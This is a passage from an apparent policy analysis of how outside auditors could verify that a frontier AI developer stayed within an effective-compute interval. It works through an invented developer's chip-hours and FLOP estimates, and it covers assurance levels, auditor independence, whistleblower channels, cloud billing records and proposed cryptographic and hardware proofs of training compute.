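The auditor doesn't have to account for every chip-hour. In the invented case, a model trained with the new methods crosses the fourfold line at 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP (4 × 3.0 × 10^25 ÷ 1.5). At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, that takes 37 million hours on H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, or about 19 million with 8-bit numbers. If the auditor can account for all but 15 million hours, no single unlisted run could have crossed the line, unless it used even better methods.

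A developer could also record a large training run under another heading, such as experiments or serving customers, so the auditor has to test the biggest entries. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier internal model. They add that if a company can't account for its compute, it may not fully understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor. The audit report should include either problem.

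Here, the new model's project shows 74 million H100-hours, and the pre-training log accounts for 53 million of them. The auditor asks about the other 21 million and learns that the company used them for reinforcement learning at about 20% utilisation, which is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Recomputing the FLOP

Erben and colleagues propose a concordance check for regulators. The developer reports its training compute twice, once calculated from the hardware and once from the model's parameters and data, and the regulator compares the figures. The regulator can also add its own estimate, for example from the energy used in training. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2, so a small gap is weak evidence of non-compliance. An implausibly large gap would be stronger evidence, and the researchers give more than tenfold as an example. The regulator could also ask for the inputs behind each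 figure.

A tenfold alarm is far too coarse for a fourfold interval, though it might catch a developer that grossly understated a model's compute to stay below a fixed threshold. If a developer reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model by one method and 2.7 × 10^26 by the other, the gap is ninefold and the alarm would not go off. Against a baseline of 3.0 × 10^25, the lower figure implies no growth in compute, and the higher one implies more than twice the growth allowed. Even a twofold alarm would be too loose, since an error of that size can turn a true ratio of 3 into 1.5 or 6.

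The study also recommends using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that lies closer to the lower one. In this example it is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.8 times the baseline. That might be enough for a regulator who cannot investigate further, but an auditor should find out why the estimates differ.

The invented developer would pass the check easily. Its new model has 250 billion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. All 74 million chip-hours, at the 40% utilisation measured during pre-training, give 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the average difference that Erben and colleagues found between paired estimates, so a regulator would have no reason to ask questions. An auditor inside the company would still have reason to ask, because the utilisation and number format are known there and the two methods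 should agree more closely. Even using Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the estimates differed by only 16%.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect fraud, because the regulator can only compare the developer's figures with one another. If the invented developer deleted the 21 million hours of reinforcement learning from its records, the remaining 53 million hours would give 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two methods would agree almost perfectly, more closely than with the true records. They say the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

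Even an honest developer's logs are unwieldy, because some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour. The study therefore suggests that regulators accept the total running time and averages for utilisation and the number of working chips. An on-site auditor could accept averages for most of a run and check them against the raw logs for a few randomly chosen days.

### The multiplier and the date of crossing

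To check the multiplier, the auditor needs the experiments that compared the old and new methods, including which recipes the developer trained, at what sizes, and how far it extrapolated. The auditor should ask for all the comparisons, since a developer that ran five could report only the one with the lowest multiplier.

An auditor can repeat the small runs cheaply. A run of 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $1,400 at $2 an hour, and one of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. But the baseline in the invented case took 300 times as much compute as the larger run, so the auditor would still depend on the developer's curve between those two scales.

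Precision is a bigger problem than cost. The developer's result of 3.75 is within the limit only if the multiplier is below 1.6, and the corrected result of 4.5 is over the limit only if the multiplier is at least 1.33. With the loss curve used earlier, a 1% error in measuring the reducible loss changes the multiplier by about 22%. The true multiplier could then be as low as 1.2, which would put the corrected result within the limit, or as high as 1.8, which would put the developer's result over it.

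The auditor also has to establish what the 1.5 measures. If the developer compared only pre-training methods, the gain from reinforcement learning adds to it and 4.5 is correct. If the developer compared finished models and left the reinforcement learning out of the FLOP count, the 1.5 already includes the benefit of that training, and the correct multiple is still 3.75.

If 4.5 is correct, the new model crossed the threshold at 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the way through its reinforcement learning. If that phase lasted six weeks at a steady pace, the crossing came after two weeks. A developer that allowed a month for testing, as Anthropic aimed to, should have finished testing at about the time training ended.

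### The opinion

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and to explain any exclusions, including records the company refused to show. The company could correct factual errors in a draft. The hypothetical developer might then produce evidence of reinforcement learning in its baseline.

An interval audit needs three possible verdicts: the developer kept to the interval, exceeded it, or left too little evidence to tell. The third will be common in close cases. It would also benefit a developer with something to hide, so the auditor must be free to treat a refusal to give access as evidence against the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields allow.

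### Who could audit, and with what access

What an auditor can conclude depends on how much the audit relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by this reliance. They call the costs of these levels very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Evidence on compute | Could it reveal an undisclosed run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | No | $300,000–600,000 |
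| AAL-2 | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs and full compute accounting | Major runs, if the accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Even relatively small runs | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted the invented developer's figure of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An AAL-2 auditor could have found the reinforcement learning in the allocation records, but would have missed any model missing from them. An auditor would need at least AAL-3 to say that no unreleased model had exceeded the interval. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2,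 the public would still have to trust a developer's list of runs.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how deeply evaluators can examine a model, what information they receive and how long they have. It defines three levels, from querying the model to full access to its internals, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

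The taxonomy suits people who test what a model can do, but it fits a compute audit poorly. With full access to the weights, an auditor could count the parameters but not the chip-hours. The main kinds of information that the paper lists are training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, none of which would show the chip-hours. Time is also a problem, since two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would hardly be enough to reconcile months of compute records. The paper lists as a risk that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can sometimes work out details of its size and architecture. An auditor could use those details to check the developer's parameter count.

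*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could review whether a company follows its own framework. It rates the Big Four accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews and for handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the AI expertise but no record of compliance reviews. In a compute audit, accountants can reconcile chip-hours with invoices and job records, while AI specialists judge the counting rule and the multiplier. One firm should still take responsibility for the whole opinion, because sharing the work can make it unclear who is accountable.

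Homewood and colleagues also suggest turning vague commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as in place or missing. For a compute interval, the controls might require staff to log the FLOP used in every large run and a named person to calculate the multiple before training passes a set point. The auditor would then test a random sample. This makes an audit cheaper, but a company can have every control in place and still use the wrong multiplier.

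### Anthropic's reviews

Anthropic already commissions two kinds of outside review, but neither is a compute audit. One is a roughly annual review of how it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic says covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". When the interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, the reviewer might have confirmed that staff had calculated the multiple without checking whether it was correct. Under the current policy, the reviewer can check that Risk Reports appeared on time, but would presumably not overrule the company's judgement that a new model was not "significantly more capable".

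The external review of Risk Reports is more substantive. Reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, publish any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering questions. But a Risk Report doesn't have to mention training compute, so the reviewers could not recompute a FLOP total unless Anthropic chose to give them the records.

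Statutory audits may not check a compute interval. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, to comply with California's law and other regulations. An Illinois auditor would probably test that framework. If Anthropic put a compute interval back into the voluntary policy alone, reviewers selected by the company would do most of the checking.

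### Independence, cost and secrecy

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to find in its favour. Homewood and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest on small audit firms, which may get a large share of their revenue from one AI developer. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors can stay below those thresholds, because there are so few frontier developers. They would prefer that auditees not pay their auditors directly, and they require this from AAL-3 upwards. They wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026.

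Anthropic's conditions for reviewers of its Risk Reports are looser on revenue. They rule out a team that relies "entirely" on work with Anthropic and its peers for its income and standing, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could meet that condition. The other conditions are stricter. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can have no close personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The policy sets no such conditions for the annual procedural reviewer.

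Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. At $2 an hour, the 74 million chip-hours in the invented case cost $148 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1%. An audit of compute alone should cost less than an AAL-2 audit, which covers much more. Staff time may matter more than cost, especially for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

A better objection is that an audit could expose secrets. A compute audit needs system logs and details of a model's architecture and development, which Homewood and colleagues rate as highly confidential. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One. Auditors who work for several developers might also unintentionally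 pass knowledge from one to another.

Companies in other industries manage these risks by making auditors work on the premises, recording which files they open and dividing the work between teams. In a compute audit, one team could see the chip records and another the training recipes, so few people outside the company would know both. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, which are among the assets a developer most wants to protect. A compute audit should therefore be less dangerous than an evaluation with full access to the model, even though it exposes more about how the developer works.

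### Publishing only the verdict

A developer could keep the full report private and publish only an attestation of whether it stayed within the interval. Homewood and colleagues include a similar option, in which a company announces that a review took place and perhaps its overall result. Technology companies already do this with security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and share the full reports only under non-disclosure agreements.

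Such an attestation would add little to Anthropic's sentence about Claude Opus 4.1 except the signature of someone other than the developer. In the invented case, an honest auditor could sign either "kept" or "exceeded", depending on whether reinforcement learning counted. The attestation should therefore name the baseline and its assessment date, give the counting rule in a sentence, state whether it covers unreleased models, and specify the level of assurance. A rival could not derive a FLOP total from these details.

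Homewood and colleagues object that a bare result gives outsiders minimal assurance and the company little incentive to fix problems. A developer could also publish only the audits it passes. Promising before the audit to publish the verdict either way would prevent that. The attestation also needs an end date. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, and a verdict on an interval is out of date as soon as the developer trains a larger model.

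### Whistleblowers

Even if a developer falsifies its records consistently, the engineers who spent months on a training run will know it took place. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the few measures that can expose both understated and undeclared runs. They would extend it to employees of cloud companies, who may see a large job that its owner never reported. The EU's whistleblower directive already applies to breaches of the AI Act. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would pay bounties to people who disclose unaccounted compute.

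In March 2026 Anthropic published updated rules for anonymously reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can now also make informal enquiries about possible violations. They can choose who receives a report, and one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and says that non-disparagement clauses will not stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but the reports go to people inside the company, so an outside auditor should ask to see them.

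Many employees will still stay silent. Homewood and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, and high pay. They also cite a study in which people acted dishonestly together when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. But staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior managers, so private interviews are worth the auditor's time.

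Employees also need to know what the company told the auditor. An engineer may know that reinforcement learning took 21 million chip-hours without knowing that the reported total left it out. If the developer shared the itemised compute report with its technical staff, anyone who had worked on a missing run could notice the omission.

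## Evidence that does not depend on the developer

An auditor may not notice if a developer consistently deletes chip-hours from its own records. But if the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's invoices would still show the missing hours. Researchers have also proposed technical proofs that tie a compute claim to the chips or to the trained model.

### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies that rent out AI chips have to bill their customers and keep the machines running, so they already hold much of the data a checker needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes four kinds of technical record.

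| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of chip, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

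A regulator can use the billing records to work out a customer's compute budget, the most computation the customer could have done. The calculation uses the hardware-based method again, with the number of chips and hours supplied by the provider. The paper equates 10^26 FLOP with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At NVIDIA's listed 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator still has to determine the number format. Some providers can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements from counters inside the chips.

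A compute budget is only an upper bound on any one training run, so it can more easily show that a developer stayed within its interval than that it exceeded it. If the invented developer's invoices came to 10 million H100-hours and its algorithmic multiplier was right, it could not have crossed its fourfold threshold, which takes at least 19 million. Invoices for 74 million hours wouldn't prove a breach, but they would contradict a declaration that accounted for only 53 million.

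To tighten the bound, the provider has to tell training apart from other work. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs and recognised AI work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

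Provider records help least when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its own models and also runs a cloud business, so its provider records would still come from the developer. The same problem applies to developers that own their data centres.

Compute is harder to add up when the work is spread over several providers, since each provider sees only its own part. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer computing at the rate of a very large training run would stand out even if its total at that provider stayed low. Records of data entering and leaving a cluster can also suggest whether machines elsewhere took part.

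Jurisdiction limits the data a European regulator can obtain. According to Erben and colleagues in *Training Compute Thresholds*, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on partners such as the United States. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. To check an interval, a signed statement from the provider of the total chip-hours since the last assessment would be enough to start with. The provider has its own reputation to protect, but it may not want to embarrass one of its largest customers.

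### Snapshots of the weights

Invoices show how long the chips ran but not what they were training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. It then saves a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce, where the owner can't change it.
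2. For every training run, the developer keeps a record of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector selects chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the training record that matches each fingerprint. To test whether the record is genuine, the two sides re-run parts of the training on a cluster they both trust.
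5. Governments keep a register of chip owners, so that a developer can't train on chips the inspector has never heard of.

The inspector could calculate the run's FLOP from a genuine record. The inspector could also use a complete register to rule out any large undeclared run, which is not possible with an invoice or a declaration.

The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching any run above 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP (the invented developer's limit) within a month of its end. By Shavit's formula, the inspector would have to examine about 190 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s, or about 1,900 at a company with a million. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP across a world stock of 10 million chips, which is fewer than the 280 inspectors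 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The scheme requires pausing training for each snapshot, storing intermediate weights that can take up terabytes, and re-running part of the work. Shavit does not measure the total burden on the developer, because the paper presents a design and not an experiment. It also leaves the hardest step unsolved, which is telling a genuine training record from a forged one efficiently and reliably. Another open problem is how a chip would distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology the scheme requires was not yet available.

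### Re-running part of the training

Several groups have since worked on checking the training record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines two tests. The first, which needs less computation, uses the fact that a model fits text unusually well just after training on it. If the developer's record is true, each saved version of the weights should show this effect for the data that came immediately before it. In the second, the verifier repeats selected segments of the training and checks that the resulting weights are close to those in the record. To make forgery harder, the method requires the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset.

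The less demanding test used 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the verifier sampled 1% of the data. Re-running segments of training takes additional compute. At $2 an hour, repeating 1% of the invented developer's pre-training would cost about $1 million.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Training it took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly six million times as much. They also tested saved versions of public models with up to a billion parameters.

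The test that needs less compute works best against a developer that claims more training than it did. A developer close to its assessment interval would instead have a motive to leave some training out. Choi and colleagues could detect undeclared training data only by also re-running training, and they acknowledge that they can miss modest additions. Their protocol excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and the developer can't fix it in advance. In the invented case, the developer had left out reinforcement learning. The protocol also requires the verifier to see the training data and the weights.

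*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that is closer to practical use. The training software writes a signed log with a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update. The system then replays a random 1% of updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. If each update has an independent 1% chance of selection, the chance of missing all of 300 altered updates is about 5%, and the chance of missing thousands is negligible. A verifier could also detect a training stage left out of the log, but only with access to the finished model's weights, which would not match the last fingerprint.

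In tests on two GPUs, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, keeping the log made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma call the system the first of its kind shown to work at a scale of billions of parameters with practical overheads. But it depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. They assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a large assumption because the developer has excellent engineers and would have months to try.

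Even an honest re-run may not reproduce the original numbers exactly, because the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different order of operations (*Hawkeye*, 2026). Disabling the hardware features that cause this variation would make an exact comparison possible. Otherwise the verifier has to allow some tolerance. *OVIG* (2026), for example, compares the gradients, which determine each update to the model, and sets the permitted difference by experiment.

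A zero-knowledge proof would make re-running the training unnecessary. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, so the developer could prove that it had performed every training step without showing the data or weights. However, these proofs take too long to generate to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

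### Attestation by the chips

Hardware could perform some of the verifier's checks. Recent AI chips contain a secret key, fixed at manufacture, that they can use to sign a statement about the software they have loaded. In confidential computing, the chip also hides the data and code, even from the machine's owner. A developer could in principle combine these two features to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the idea to re-running parts of a fine-tuning job. A customer selects some of the steps, and protected hardware repeats them.

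Confidential computing is improving quickly, but it has not been shown to work at anything near the scale of a frontier training run. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that it did not yet support work across several GPUs. In June *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) described NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips doing so in groups of up to eight. In August *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported the speed of training and inference on one machine with eight GPUs. Its tests assumed that the security worked and did not include transfers between machines. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent of 2,048 such machines.

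The attestation also has gaps. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer can't yet get signed evidence about the software that manages the links between the chips. *OVIG* warns that AI work in protected hardware can still be attacked through the host machine or the chip's internal workings.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. The table compares some of those ratings with what researchers have demonstrated.

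| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Largest demonstration described here |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Routine commercial use |
| Proof of training by re-running | Needs research and development | 2 billion parameters on two GPUs |
| Attestation of AI workloads | Needs research and development | Eight GPUs in one machine, speed only |
| FLOP meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

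A FLOP meter built into the chip would be the best way to check an interval, because it would count operations directly. H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner. The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

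Other researchers avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The proposal doesn't cover chips unknown to the verifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a GPU draws matches its declared work. The check succeeded when the reference recordings covered every declared job. But hidden training, honest training and non-AI work received almost identical scores, so an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. According to the paper, limits on hidden compute become much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

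### What a proof of compute leaves out

If these methods worked at full scale and certified 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented developer's baseline and 9.0 × 10^25 for its new model, the verifier would know that training compute had tripled. The verifier would still need the algorithmic multiplier to determine whether effective compute had quadrupled.

Proofs could help a little with the multiplier, because the experiments that measure it can be small. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on 83 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, and *Training Witnesses* covers models of that size. A developer could certify that each run in its comparison of old and new methods took place as described. The certificates wouldn't show that the developer had tuned the old methods as carefully as the new ones, that it had submitted every comparison it made, or that the result held at 30,000 times the compute.

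A proof of compute cannot show that an assessment was comprehensive. With confidential computing, a developer may eventually be able to prove that it ran a given test on a given model and got a certain score. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests covered the right dangers and whether staff had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

It is much easier to prove which model was the baseline. Shavit suggests that companies could already publish hashes of their training records. A developer could likewise publish a dated hash of the weights of each model it assesses. The hash would reveal nothing useful to a rival, and the developer could not later substitute a different baseline.

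### A sealed measurement of the multiple

On the performance reading, the multiple depends on how well the new model performs relative to the baseline's scaling curve, not on the compute used to train it. A verifier could therefore check the multiple without verifying an enormous training run. The developer and the verifier would need a sealed computation that takes both models and the test data as inputs and reveals only the multiple.

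No published system appears to do this. The closest is zkLLMPoT, which proves a model's loss on text that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor and developer agree on the model's architecture and on what to measure.
2. The developer commits to the weights. This works like handing over a sealed envelope, because the developer can't change the weights afterwards and the auditor can't read them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer can't train the model to do well on it.
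4. The developer calculates the loss and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights give that result.

The proof covers only the finished model, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes this approach from proofs that certify each training step. The protocol can also show that a model improves on a committed reference model, which could be the baseline from the last assessment.

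Converting the difference between two losses into a multiple of effective compute requires the slope of the baseline's scaling curve, so the sealed computation would need that curve as well. The developer could commit to several small models trained with the baseline's methods, prove the loss of each, and use a training log to certify their compute. These pieces exist as separate prototypes, but even if they were combined, the curve would still have to be extrapolated from the small models to the baseline's full size.

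Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. The auditor can check a proof for a 512-token text in under half a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a 250-billion-parameter model would take about 42 minutes per text, and 1,000 texts would take about a month on the same hardware, which is slow but acceptable for a check done once or twice a year.

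Precision and secrecy are more serious obstacles. The proof uses a rounded copy of the weights, and even a small error in the loss can change the multiple considerably. The auditor also has to know the architecture, which leading developers keep secret.

Liang and colleagues mainly considered a company that exaggerates how good its model is, but a company trying to avoid an assessment would want its new model to look weak. The proof guarantees the committed weights' loss, but not that customers or staff use those weights. To show that, the developer would need a second kind of proof, also described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, that a given answer came from the committed model.

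Confidential computing may be the quicker route. Testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the eight-GPU limit matters much less. The developer would supply both models in encrypted form, the auditor would supply private test questions, and an agreed program would release only the result. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot of AI safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. To measure an effective-compute multiple, such a test would also need the baseline and its scaling curve. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and would first have to agree on the datasets and weights that Anthropic never published for its fourfold interval.
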